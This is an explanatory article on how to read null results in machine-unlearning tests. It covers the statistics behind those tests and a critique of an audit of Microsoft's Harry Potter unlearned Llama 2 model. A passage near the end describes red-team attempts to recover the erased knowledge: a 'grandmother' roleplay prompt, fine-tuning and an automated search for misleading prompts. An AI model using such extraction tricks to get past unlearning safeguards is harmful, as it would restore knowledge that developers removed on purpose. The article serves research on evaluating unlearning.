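# Null results in machine unlearning: telling a real effect from no effect and from general damage

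## Machine unlearning and the three comparisons used to test it

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen knowledge or shows chosen behaviour, while keeping its other abilities intact. Most recent work concerns large language models, which train on huge collections of text and can sometimes repeat parts of it word for word. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted text would remove the unwanted knowledge or behaviour, but it is too expensive to do for every request, so researchers look for cheaper ways to alter the existing model. Tests of whether the alteration worked often give results near chance, with no difference found, and how much such a result shows depends first on what the tester compared.

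There are several reasons to make a model unlearn something. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their data in certain circumstances. Erasing a record from a database does not change a model that has already trained on it, and *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) points out that the regulation's Article 17 does not define how to test a trained model for what is left. Copyright holders have also gone to court over their texts. The survey *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024) explains that copyright protects the wording of a text but not the facts in it, whereas privacy concerns a sensitive fact however it is worded. Developers also worry about hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, and about bad behaviour that a model has learned from biased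 or mislabelled data.

Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) argued in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* that what counts as "forgetting" depends on the purpose. To remove a bias, they want the model to get the forgotten examples wrong as often as possible. To protect a person's privacy, they want it to get them wrong only as often as a model that never saw them, because an unusually high error rate on that person's data can reveal that it was deleted.

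The *forget set* is the records, facts or behaviours that the model should lose, and the *retain set* is the data on which its behaviour should stay the same. The *original model* is the model before unlearning, trained on both sets. An unlearning method turns it into the *unlearned model*. The *retrained reference* is a model trained by the same procedure without the forget set. Researchers use it as the standard for a completed deletion, though some dispute this choice.

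### Four methods

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to make the training text more probable. *Gradient ascent* adjusts them in the opposite direction to make the text in the forget set less probable. It has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed on a simplified classifier that each step can keep changing the model by a constant amount even after the model has stopped predicting the record. In language models, they found that usefulness quickly dropped to zero and the output became gibberish.

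*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) is their repair. Write p for the probability that the model now gives to a forget-set answer, and p₀ for the probability that the original model gave it. NPO minimises

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where β is a setting that the developer chooses. As p falls towards zero this quantity levels off at zero, so the push on a record fades once the model has lost it. Gradient ascent minimises log p, which has no floor. The two methods meet when β shrinks towards zero.

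*Representation misdirection* (RMU) changes the lists of numbers that a layer of the model computes for each piece of text. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes RMU as training the model so that forget-set text produces numbers close to a fixed random vector, while retain-set text produces numbers close to those of the original model.

*SCRUB*, from Kurmanji and colleagues, keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a "teacher" and trains a "student" that starts as an identical copy. Training alternates between matching the teacher's output probabilities on the retain set and moving away from them on the forget set. Because this can raise the forget-set error too high for privacy, a variant restores the saved checkpoint whose forget-set error is closest to the error on comparable unseen data.

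### Two aims that come apart

Suppose a newspaper asks a developer to make a model unlearn one report of an election. A model retrained without that report will still name the winner, because a hundred other reports named the winner too. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish two aims of unlearning. Under the data-level aim, the model should behave as if it had never trained on those exact records. Under the knowledge-level aim, it should lack everything that anyone could learn or derive from them. The retrained model meets the data-level aim completely but fails the knowledge-level one. Jia and colleagues also found that a model can count as having unlearned a novel by the usual measures, yet show no notable unlearning on fan fiction derived from the same novel.

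*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, shows how far apart the aims are. It tested several models with questions about the news articles in the forget set and scored their answers by overlap with the correct ones, on a scale to 100. The original model scored 63.9, and the retrained reference, which was never trained on those articles, scored 33.1. Some of that 33.1 probably comes from shared wording rather than knowledge. Gradient ascent brought the score to 0, which looks perfect if the aim is to remove the knowledge, but is 33 points too low if the aim is for the model to behave as if it had never been trained on the articles.

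Most safety work pursues the knowledge-level aim. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, to measure hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The published version of their paper, *The WMDP Benchmark*, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions and also introduced RMU. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get 25 percent right. Developers hope accuracy will fall to about that level while scores on tests of general ability hold up. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) classes WMDP among the open-ended tasks, where experimenters start with an existing model and nobody has a definite list of the training records behind the knowledge. They therefore usually can't retrain a reference model without those records. In MUSE and similar fine-grained tasks, experimenters can train a second model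 without the forget set because they put that set into the first model themselves.

### Three comparisons

A *before-after comparison* tests whether the unlearned model differs from the original model. Both models answer the same prompts, and the tester looks for systematic differences between their answers. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes a description of how the two models' answers differ. A discriminator (any model or statistic that scores outputs or records so that a tester can tell two groups apart) then scores answers for that difference, and a statistical test checks whether the two models' scores differ significantly. If the evaluation finds no difference after an unlearning attempt, either the unlearning failed or the test was not sensitive enough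 to detect the change.

A *reference comparison* tests whether the unlearned model differs from the retrained reference. According to *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026), the standard audit compares the two models' accuracy on the removed data, the kept data and a held-out test set. The desired result is no difference between the models.

A *membership comparison* needs only one model. It tests whether forget-set records score differently from records the model never trained on. Gulati and Wunder, for instance, take the model's loss on a record, which measures how badly the model predicts its text, and divide it by the base model's loss before fine-tuning. If the two groups of records score alike, this score does not detect that the forget set was in the training data, though a better score might. The unseen records may also be a poor match for the forget set, in which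 case a result at chance need not mean that no trace of the forget set remains. Or the model may have become so bad at predicting any text that both groups score alike.

| Comparison | What the tester sets side by side | What "no difference found" means |
|---|---|---|
| Before-after | Unlearned model and original model | Failure: no detected change |
| Reference | Unlearned model and retrained reference | Success: the model behaves like one that never had the forget set |
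| Membership | Forget-set records and never-trained records, on one model | At most, the absence of one kind of trace |

Suppose a company receives a deletion request, leaves the model's weights unchanged, and claims to have complied. A before-after comparison will find no difference at all. The reference and membership comparisons will both find one, provided that the forget set affected the original model and the tests can detect that effect. If a second company honors the request by retraining from scratch, its before-after comparison should show a difference on the forget set, and its reference comparison should show none beyond the variation between training runs. Both companies could therefore report "no significant difference", the first from its before-after comparison and the second from its reference comparison.

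Some measures combine the designs. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) proposes a statistic that uses both the original and the unlearned model, and tests whether it separates forget-set records from retain-set records. This amounts to a before-after comparison with the retain set as a control. The person who asked for the deletion would want a clear separation, as evidence that something happened to their data in particular.

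### The AUC and the language of tests

Many before-after and membership comparisons produce a single number, the *AUC* (area under the curve). It is the probability that a random item from one group scores higher than a random item from the other, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level.

With small groups, the AUC can be worked out by hand. Suppose a discriminator gives three forget-set records the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unseen records the scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each forget-set record with each unseen record gives nine pairs. The 0.9 is higher than all three unseen scores, and the 0.7 and 0.4 are each higher than two. The forget-set record therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.78. If the lowest forget-set score were 0.3 instead of 0.4, it would be higher than one unseen score and tied with another. A tie counts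 as half, so the total would be 6.5 out of 9, or 0.72.

The direction of the score is arbitrary. Reversing the scale, so that familiar text scores low, changes the 0.78 to 0.22 with no loss of information. A score with an AUC near 0 therefore separates the groups as well as one with an AUC near 1. Lee and colleagues got an AUC of almost exactly 0 on their original model, so their score distinguished trained-on articles from unseen ones nearly without error. For the same reason, Gulati and Wunder accept only values between 0.45 and 0.55 as near chance. They fixed this range before their main runs and do not present it as a statistical test.

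The AUC can be used on any items that a tester can score, even whole models. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models with a piece of target knowledge and 30 without it, then used the AUC to test how well each common measure of unlearning separates the two groups. A count of overlapping words had an AUC of 0.79.

With only six records, an AUC of 0.78 could arise by chance. The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is no difference of the kind tested and that any gap in the data is due to chance. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that assumption is true. In the example, the six scores could be split between the two groups in 20 equally likely ways under the null hypothesis, and four of them give the forget set an AUC of 7/9 or more. The p-value is therefore 4/20, or 0.20, so the result is weak evidence of a difference.

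A *false positive* is a result that shows a difference where none exists. Researchers commonly set their threshold to allow false positives at most 5 percent of the time. *Power* is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. With three records in each group and a 5 percent threshold, only a perfect separation counts as a finding, since chance alone would produce one 1 time in 20. The test would usually miss a moderate but real effect and give a null result. More records raise the power, and smaller effects require more records to detect.

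### Forget quality and privacy leakage

The most common reference comparison for language models comes from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Because these authors do not exist, a model can have learned about them only from the benchmark's training data, and not from other sources like the hundred other newspaper reports. The benchmark offers forget sets of 2, 10 and 20 authors (1, 5 and 10 percent), which contain 40, 200 and 400 questions.

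For each question in the forget set, Maini and colleagues compute a *truth ratio*, which is the average probability the model gives to several wrong answers divided by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the right one, with an adjustment for length. A model that has learned the fact gives the right answer a higher probability, so its ratio is low. The unlearned model and the retrained reference each produce a distribution of ratios. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is the largest difference, at any cut-off, in the share of questions with ratios below it. The test's p-value is the *forget quality*.

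A high p-value counts as success here, unlike in medicine or psychology, where a small p-value is the discovery. When Maini and colleagues compared a model trained on everything with one that had never seen the forget set, they got a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, which indicates no unlearning. Two models trained only on the retain set and tested on it gave a p-value of 0.90.

A high p-value can mean that two models behave alike, or that the test had too little data to tell them apart. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) approximates forget quality as 2·exp(−nD²), where n is the number of forget-set questions and D is the largest gap. For a gap of 0.1, 400 questions give about 0.04, which fails at the usual 5 percent threshold, while 200 questions give 0.27, which passes. With 40 questions, the approximation exceeds 1, so the p-value is at its maximum. Positive evidence that the models behave alike would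 require an *equivalence test*, in which a positive result means that a difference is smaller than a stated margin.

Some results on the small split are still informative. None of the four baseline methods that Maini and colleagues tried scored above 0.05 on the 1 percent forget set. By the same approximation, the largest gap was above 0.30 in every case, which is large enough to detect with 40 questions.

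Measures with the same name can use different comparisons. *SOUL* (2024) also reports a "forget quality" from a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, but its test compares the forget set with the retain set, and the reported figure is 1 minus the p-value. A high value still counts as success, but here it means that the test found a difference.

MUSE, which grades unlearned models on six criteria ranging from verbatim recall to repeated deletion requests, combines a membership comparison with a reference. Its privacy-leakage score starts from the AUC between forget-set and unseen texts, computed once on the unlearned model and once on the retrained reference:

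leakage = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained reference) / AUC of retrained reference.

The target score is zero. On the news articles, the retrained reference had an AUC of 0.47. The original model, with an AUC of about 0, should score (0 − 0.47)/0.47, or −100 percent, and Lee and colleagues report −99.8. A negative score means that the forget set still resembles training data on the membership test, and a positive score means that it resembles training data less than unseen text does. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the underlying membership score may vary a good deal with the sample of texts.

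A ruined model can also score well on leakage. Gradient ascent, applied to the news articles with nothing to protect the retain set, had a leakage of 5.2 percent. That is just outside the benchmark's accepted range of plus or minus 5, and closer to zero than the result of any of the other seven methods. But the model's score on questions about the retain set fell from 55.2 to 0.

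## An audit of the Harry Potter unlearned model that found almost no difference

Researchers can also use a before-after comparison to look for side effects. A null result is then good news, because it suggests that the unlearning did not change the rest of the model. Quintin Pope and three colleagues took this approach in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (May 2026). One of the models they audited was a version of Meta's Llama 2 language model that two Microsoft researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They compared it with the original on three *prompt banks* (fixed collections of prompts) and found almost no difference on two of them.

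### How the model was made to forget

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) looked for a neutral replacement for every word, namely the word that a model not trained on the books would predict. They decided against gradient ascent because it can damage knowledge unrelated to the books. If a character says "My name is Harry", for example, making "Harry" less probable would mostly damage the model's understanding of the phrase "my name is".

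They combined two ways of finding it. For one, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that its predictions leaned even more towards Harry Potter. Any word that scored higher in this reinforced copy was probably specific to the books. For the other, GPT-4 compiled a dictionary of about 1,500 names and phrases with neutral substitutes, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The original model then read the books with the substitutes in place. Each candidate for the next word received the score

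neutral score = s − 5 · max(0, r − s),

where s is the original model's score on the text with substitutes and r is the reinforced copy's score on the real text. The word with the highest neutral score became the target. Eldan and Russinovich then fine-tuned the original model, meaning that they trained it briefly on new data, to predict these targets when it read the real books. This took about one hour of GPU time. Llama 2's original training had taken over 184,000.

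Eldan and Russinovich tested the unlearned model on 300 prompts written with GPT-4's help and graded the completions for signs of familiarity with the books. The "familiarity" score, which would be 1 if every completion revealed details unique to the series, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. The unlearned model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". Accuracy on seven general benchmarks dropped by at most 2.6 percentage points. The model still leaked a few details, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich warned that the method could remove more than its target, and they released the model so that others could try to extract knowledge of the books from it.

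### How the audit worked

Pope and colleagues drew their prompts from three existing datasets. Persona has 135 categories of statements about traits and values, from agreeableness to a desire for power, with 1,000 statements in each. They asked the model whether it would say each statement. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens to people who eat watermelon seeds. BOLD has the openings of 23,679 Wikipedia sentences about professions, gender, race, religion and politics, and the model has to finish each sentence.

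They then grouped the prompts into contexts, so that a difference would have to recur across related prompts to count. Persona was already divided into 135 categories, which they used as contexts. For the other two banks, they grouped prompts with similar meanings, making 15 contexts for TruthfulQA and 50 for BOLD. Both models answered the same prompts under the same settings, in at most 112 tokens (words or pieces of words).

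Pope and colleagues set aside some of the prompts in each context for testing. GPT-5 read 20 answers by each model to the remaining prompts and wrote a short description, called a hypothesis, of how the two sets differed. Another language model, Qwen3, acted as the discriminator. It received the hypothesis and one unlabeled answer to a held-out prompt, and rated from 0 to 100 how well the answer fitted the description of the original model. A hypothesis that fits the first answers only by chance is unlikely to keep working on answers that GPT-5 never saw. Qwen3 made 400 such ratings for each hypothesis about the unlearned model, 200 on each model's answers.

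A Mann-Whitney test then compared the two sets of ratings. It computes the AUC over all 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs of one answer from each model, then derives a p-value. The test was one-sided, so a difference could count as a finding only if the original model's answers tended to get higher ratings, giving an AUC above 0.5.

With 135 tests and a threshold of 5 percent, about seven hypotheses would pass by chance even if the two models were identical. Pope and colleagues therefore applied the *Benjamini-Hochberg correction*, which limits the expected share of false positives among the hypotheses that pass. The procedure sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and gives the i-th one a limit of 0.05 · i/M. The largest p-value that stays within its limit passes, and so do all the smaller ones. For the 50 hypotheses from BOLD, the limits rise from 0.001 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001.

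Under this rule, a finding needs less evidence when there are other findings alongside it. For example, an AUC of 0.588 on 400 ratings corresponds to a p-value of about 0.001. A hypothesis with that result would pass easily as one of ten findings on BOLD, where the tenth limit is 0.01, but would fail as the only finding among Persona's 135 hypotheses, where the first limit is below 0.0004.

### What the audit found

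Pope and colleagues ran the same audit on two other altered models. One was a Llama 3.1 model trained on step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning distillation). The other was a Llama 3 model whose weights they had edited directly to add ten new facts. The table gives the number of hypotheses that passed, averaged over three runs, with their mean AUC in brackets.

| Change to the model | Persona (135 hypotheses) | TruthfulQA (15) | BOLD (50) |
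|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (0.740) | 12.7 (0.707) | 25.3 (0.703) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 (0.626) | 12.7 (0.705) | 37.3 (0.709) |
| Harry Potter unlearning | 0 | 0.67 (0.578) | 10 (0.588) |

The paper's running text lists the distillation counts in a different order, which gives TruthfulQA 25. That can't be right, since TruthfulQA had only 15 hypotheses.

The audit used 400 ratings per hypothesis for the unlearned model, compared with 200 for knowledge editing and 120 for distillation. Its test was therefore most sensitive for the unlearned model, so a lack of data does not explain why it found the fewest differences there. The average of 0.67 on TruthfulQA represents a total of two hypotheses across three runs.

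The ten hypotheses on BOLD were fairly consistent, and none mentioned Harry Potter. The original model finished sentences with names, dates and details, while the unlearned model more often left a blank, asked the user to supply the missing word, or wrote something vague. The unlearned model also made more factual mistakes. The strongest hypothesis, with an AUC of 0.644, came from prompts about religious groups. The original model could state when the name "Churches of Christ" came into use, while the unlearned one left sentences unfinished and wrote about liturgical gloves in Buddhism. Another hypothesis concerned careers in psychology and education.

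Pope and colleagues suggest that unlearning weakened the model's ability to recall facts about named people and things, which it needs for BOLD's prompts but not for Persona's. This fits how Eldan and Russinovich trained the model to replace specific names with generic words, which it may have begun to do more widely. The effect is mild. An AUC of 0.588 means that, given one answer from each model, the discriminator would correctly tell which model wrote which about 59 times out of 100.

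The paper names the original model only as Llama2-7B, but Microsoft's page for the unlearned model says it was made from the chat version, which was trained further to hold conversations. If the audit had used the version without that training, Persona should have found many differences unrelated to Harry Potter. It found none, which suggests that Pope and colleagues used the chat version.

### How far the null supports their reading

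Pope and colleagues conclude from the zero on Persona that the unlearning avoided large side effects on values and personality, and that their method does not report differences where there are none. The zero alone can't establish both, because the first conclusion assumes that the method was sensitive enough to find a difference, and the second assumes that there was none to find. The second has some independent support, because the Benjamini-Hochberg correction is designed to keep false positives rare. Comparing the original model with itself would have tested it directly.

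To check the audit's sensitivity, Pope and colleagues planted differences of their own. They instructed a copy of one of Google's Gemini models to answer like a certain kind of person, such as a narcissist or a Hindu. They did this with 36 personas, and each time they ran the audit on prompts about all 36. Their averages exclude the prompts about the planted persona itself, on which the method almost always identified it. In the other 35 contexts, an average of 34.6 hypotheses passed, with a mean AUC of 0.94. A separate language model judged that the hypothesis also identified the planted persona in about 65 percent of these contexts.

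This is a good result, but an AUC of 0.94 is a very large difference. An instruction to play a role affects nearly every answer, whereas Eldan and Russinovich were targeting one series of books. Pope and colleagues also chose the 36 personas because they show up in free text, and used a different model. The experiment shows that the method catches large differences, but not how often it would catch one the size of that found on BOLD, because nobody introduced a difference that small to test it.

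The knowledge-editing audit is better evidence on this point. The edits changed only ten facts in a model of similar size, and the usual yes-or-no scores on Persona moved by only 0.015 on average. The audit still validated 41 hypotheses on the Persona prompts. On other prompts, the edited model kept bringing up the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, and it described actors as exiles and political prisoners. One of the edits had made Tirana, the capital of Albania, the place where a man was living when he died. So the method can find side effects that standard scores miss. Nobody knows how many it overlooked, because there is no list of the true side effects to check against.

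One result suggests that the method missed a change in the unlearned model. On Persona's statements in favour of utilitarianism, the probability that the model would agree fell by 0.089 after unlearning. GPT-5 likewise hypothesised that the original model endorsed maximising happiness more readily and the unlearned one gave more mixed answers, but this hypothesis failed the test, with an AUC of only 0.543. Pope and colleagues count the failure as proper restraint. The result looks at least as much like a small real change that the test could not confirm, although one category out of 135 may just be an outlier.

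The choice of prompts matters even more than the size of the effect. In the persona experiment, a model instructed to be a Confucian showed its persona in 87 percent of the other 35 contexts, but one instructed to oppose LGBTQ rights did so in only 10 percent. Pope and colleagues think the second model resisted adopting its persona. Other personas, such as a supporter of gun rights, showed clearly only when the prompts touched on related issues. If a model can adopt a persona as instructed without showing it on most subjects, prompts can easily miss a narrower change.

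None of the three prompt banks targets Harry Potter. The zero on Persona therefore concerns side effects, and could occur whether or not the model forgot the books. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on the prompt bank, and propose that future versions search for prompts on which the models differ. Adding a Harry Potter bank would have been simpler. At their average cost of about 9 cents per hypothesis, a bank with 50 contexts would have added roughly $5 in fees. It would also have given them a positive control, a run with a known effect, on the model they were auditing.

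### Direct tests of the model's Harry Potter knowledge

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the released model's knowledge of Harry Potter directly. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, they repeated the familiarity test, and the unlearned model scored 77 percent lower than the original. Its score was 0.09, well above the 0.007 that Eldan and Russinovich had reported, perhaps partly because a newer version of GPT-4 did the grading. The unlearned model also scored lower than the original in Spanish and Russian. Some tricks, such as a prompt in which the user's grandmother used to read the books aloud, raised its score a little. Fine-tuning on 8,000 sentences from the first three books raised it close to the original model's score before fine-tuning.

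Lynch and colleagues also tested both models on 1,239 trivia questions. The gap between the models shrank to a small one when they only had to choose between two answers, and the unlearned model did slightly better than the original when they had to write a short answer. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity test overstates how well this kind of unlearning works. A high score on that test requires words peculiar to the books, which Eldan and Russinovich trained the model to avoid, while choosing between "A" and "B" requires no such words. This explanation fits the two-choice questions better than the short answers, many of which must call for a name from the books.

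The audit also used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes internally rather than on its answers. On the easier questions, the probes identified the right answer as accurately from the unlearned model as from the original.

Smaller tests also suggest that some knowledge of the books survives unlearning. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, put ten queries to the released model, and two of the answers named Harry Potter but gave the wrong author. One said that "muggle" comes from the Harry Potter series "by Terry Pratchett", and the other credited the series to a Michael Scott. The test was very small, and Shostack did not put the same queries to the original model. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) also reports that the unlearned model answered some questions about the books correctly. To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter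 is Still Here!*, applied the same unlearning method to Llama 2 themselves. Their unlearned model made no references to the series on ordinary prompts, but it did in 8.4 percent of cases when they used an automated search to find misleading text to add to the prompts. The original model referred to the series in 32.7 percent of cases on ordinary prompts.

Whether these leftovers count as a failure depends on the aim. Eldan and Russinovich set out to imitate a model retrained without the books, which is the data-level aim. Such a model would still know a good deal about Harry Potter from encyclopedias, reviews and fan sites. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue that a retrained model is therefore a poor standard, because it could still infer much about the stories from Wikipedia. Microsoft's promise on its page goes beyond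 the data-level aim to the removal of almost all knowledge of the series, including what the model had learned from other sources such as Wikipedia. The trivia results show that the model falls well short of that promise. Nobody can say whether it meets the data-level aim, because Eldan and Russinovich had no access to Llama 2's training data and so could not train a reference model without the books.

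Lynch and colleagues also looked for side effects, but on subjects much closer to Harry Potter than those Pope and colleagues tested. They wrote about 50 prompts on each of five related subjects: English mythology, the making of the Harry Potter films, *The Lord of the Rings*, *The Wizard of Oz* and the game Dungeons & Dragons. The unlearned model showed less familiarity than the original with four of the five, with marked drops for English mythology and the films. Eldan and Russinovich had warned of this kind of damage. Together with the BOLD results, it suggests that the side effects mostly involve names and related subjects, which the Persona and TruthfulQA prompts rarely cover.

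### Explanations that the near-null leaves open

Pope and colleagues give the simplest explanation of the zero on Persona, that the model's professed values and personality changed little. The direct tests do not contradict this, because they measure what the model knows. The explanation is also plausible because Eldan and Russinovich trained the model so briefly and on such specific text.

The change may also have been too small to detect. By the paper's planning formula, a Persona hypothesis needed an AUC of about 0.60 to pass alone, higher than the average for findings on BOLD. The audit would probably have missed a slight shift in a few of the 135 categories.

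GPT-5 may instead have failed to describe a larger difference. The method tests whether a description helps another language model, the discriminator, tell the two sets of answers apart, and GPT-5 wrote that description after reading 20 answers from each model. If unlearning had made the model say something bizarre in one answer out of 50, the chance that none of its 20 answers would contain an example is 0.98²⁰, or about two in three. GPT-5 would then have nothing to describe. Even a good description helps only if the discriminator can apply it, and a description that attributes the difference to the wrong model fails because the test is one-sided.

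The change may also be in subjects that the prompts never raised, as the drops for English mythology and the Harry Potter films were. An unlearning run that did nothing could also produce a null this complete, and the Persona result alone cannot rule that out. The differences on BOLD, or a question about Harry Potter's two best friends, are needed to show that the audit was comparing two different models.

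## What an AUC near 0.5 shows

Papers on unlearning often treat an AUC near 0.5 as evidence that nothing is left to find. *UNO* (2025), for instance, proposes an unlearning method for generative models, tests it with a membership comparison based on the model's loss, and infers minimal leakage from AUCs close to 0.5. This inference assumes that the measured AUC is close to the true AUC, the value that unlimited data would give. It also assumes that a true AUC near 0.5 means the scores contain no useful information, and that any difference that matters would show up in the scores.

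An AUC is an average over all pairs of items, so it can stay near 0.5 while a few records stand out clearly. Suppose a score identifies 4 of every 100 forget-set records with certainty and is useless for the other 96. The AUC is then 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52. UNO's figures are consistent with something like this. In one test of the forget set against the retain set, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of one group correctly flagged between 1 and 4 percent of the other, compared with the 1 percent that guessing would have flagged.

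### The standard error of an AUC

A measured AUC varies by chance with the items in the sample. Its *standard error* is the typical size of this variation. Under the null hypothesis, the standard error has a simple formula, which Pope and colleagues used to plan the Harry Potter audit.

Take m items from one group and n from the other, N in total, and rank all N scores from lowest to highest. If there are no ties, the AUC depends only on R, the sum of the first group's ranks:

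AUC = (R − m(m + 1)/2) / (mn).

Under the null hypothesis, every set of m ranks is equally likely to be the first group's. The variance of R is then mn(N + 1)/12, the standard result for a sum of m numbers drawn at random from 1 to N without repeats. Dividing by (mn)² gives the variance of the AUC, (N + 1)/(12mn). With equal groups, m = n = N/2, this becomes (N + 1)/(3N²), and its square root is very nearly

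standard error = 1/√(3N).

For the audit's 400 ratings per hypothesis, that is 1/√1200, or 0.029. Halving it would take four times as many ratings.

A one-sided test at the 5 percent level requires a result 1.645 standard errors above 0.5, which here means an AUC of about 0.55. A lone finding among Persona's 135 hypotheses had to meet a stricter level of 0.05/135, which requires 3.37 standard errors, or an AUC of 0.598. The formula agrees well with the audit's reported results. On BOLD, about ten of 50 hypotheses passed. The significance limit for the tenth was 0.01, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.567, and the weakest hypothesis to pass had an average AUC of 0.569.

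### How small an effect the audit could detect

If the true AUC for one Persona category is 0.55, the measured value will fall above 0.55 about as often as below it, so a test with its threshold near 0.55 will miss the effect about half the time. At the strict level, the test detects the effect only if the measured AUC is at least 1.64 standard errors above the true value, which happens only 5 percent of the time.

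To detect a true AUC of 0.5 + Δ with 80 percent power, a tester needs about

N = (z + 0.842)² / (3Δ²)

ratings, where z is the number of standard errors that the significance level requires.

| Significance level | Smallest significant AUC, 400 ratings | Power for a true AUC of 0.55, 400 ratings | Ratings needed for 80 percent power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.548 | 53 percent | 825 |
| 0.05/135 | 0.598 | 5 percent | 2,370 |

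The number of ratings needed grows with the square of 1/Δ. Even at the 5 percent level, a tester would need about 5,150 ratings to detect the AUC of 0.52 from the example with four exposed records.

A shortage of prompts would have been a bigger obstacle to a larger audit than money. At the prices that Pope and colleagues list, going from 400 to 2,370 ratings for all 135 Persona hypotheses would have added about $21 per run. But each model would have had to give half of the 2,370 answers, or 1,185, and each Persona category has only 1,000 statements, some of which had to go to GPT-5 for writing the hypotheses. Each model would therefore have had to answer some statements more than once.

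Repeated answers are a problem because the formula assumes that ratings are independent, and ratings that share a prompt are not. This already affects TruthfulQA, whose contexts have only about 54 questions each, so the 400 ratings for a hypothesis averaged at least seven per question. Repetition does little harm if some questions draw high ratings whichever model answers, because both models answered the same questions. It matters if the models differ on some questions and not on others, because seven ratings on one question then give less information about the whole context than one rating on each of seven questions. If ratings on the same question had a correlation of 0.2, the usual correction would divide N by 1 + 6 × 0.2 = 2.2. The 400 ratings would then count as about 180 independent ratings, and the standard error would rise from 0.029 to 0.043.

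The audit was far more likely to detect a slight change that affected every category, because the Benjamini-Hochberg limits loosen as more hypotheses pass. If all 135 Persona hypotheses had a true AUC of 0.55, about 48 should have passed in each run, but none did in three runs. The mean AUC over the Persona hypotheses was also 0.50, and the standard error of a mean of 135 such values is only about 0.0025. The null result on Persona is therefore good evidence against a slight shift in every category, at least of a kind GPT-5 could describe, but not against one confined to a few categories.

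### Showing that a difference is small

With 400 ratings, a measured AUC of 0.51 does not differ significantly from 0.5 or from 0.55. To claim that the effect is negligible, a tester needs an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as some margin.

The most common version uses two one-sided tests (TOST). Suppose the tester chooses the range from 0.45 to 0.55, which Gulati and Wunder accept as near chance. One test is of the hypothesis that the true AUC is 0.45 or lower, and the other is of the hypothesis that it is 0.55 or higher. If the tester can reject both hypotheses at the 5 percent level, they can claim that the true AUC lies inside the range. This requires the measured AUC to be at least 1.645 standard errors inside each limit.

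With 400 ratings, 1.645 standard errors is 0.0475, almost the whole margin of 0.05, so only a measured AUC between about 0.4975 and 0.5025 would pass. Even if the true AUC were exactly 0.5, the measured AUC would fall in that range only 7 percent of the time. With fewer than about 360 ratings, no result could pass.

For 80 percent power when the truth is 0.5, the tester can allow a 10 percent chance of falling too close to each limit. The 10 percent point of the normal distribution is 1.282 standard errors from the centre, so

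N = (1.645 + 1.282)² / (3 × 0.05²) ≈ 1,140.

The measured AUC then has to fall between 0.478 and 0.522. If the true AUC is 0.52, which is still inside the margin, the tester needs about 2,290 ratings.

Scarce data makes an ordinary test more likely to miss a real difference and an equivalence test less likely to pass. With 40 ratings and a true AUC of 0.60, an ordinary test would find no significant difference about 71 percent of the time, and a careless tester could report each of those results as a success. An equivalence test on the same ratings would never pass.

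Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, used an equivalence test to study SalUn, a method that makes an image classifier unlearn one class by changing only the weights that seem most relevant to that class. To find out whether the choice of weights matters, they compared SalUn with changing the same number of random weights and with changing all of them. They measured how easily a simple classifier could still recognise the forgotten class from the network's internal numbers. The three versions were equivalent within a margin of 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes. They estimated that a test on a noisier measure would need about 40 classes to reach 80 percent power.

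Their result also shows that the conclusion depends on what the tester compares. On CIFAR-10, the three versions were equivalent to one another, but all of them left the forgotten class about 52 points more recognisable than it was in the retrained reference, so none was close to a completed deletion.

A failed equivalence test does not prove a difference. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether NPO had returned fine-tuned models to the way they wrote before fine-tuning, with a margin of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. No measure passed, and the paper describes equivalence as "rejected". That is reasonable for plot similarity in English, where the mean fell from 0.98 to 0.79, well beyond the margin. But narrative voice in Dutch moved only from 1.0 to 0.979, which is within the margin. That result is inconclusive because there was too little data, and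 the paper acknowledges its small samples.

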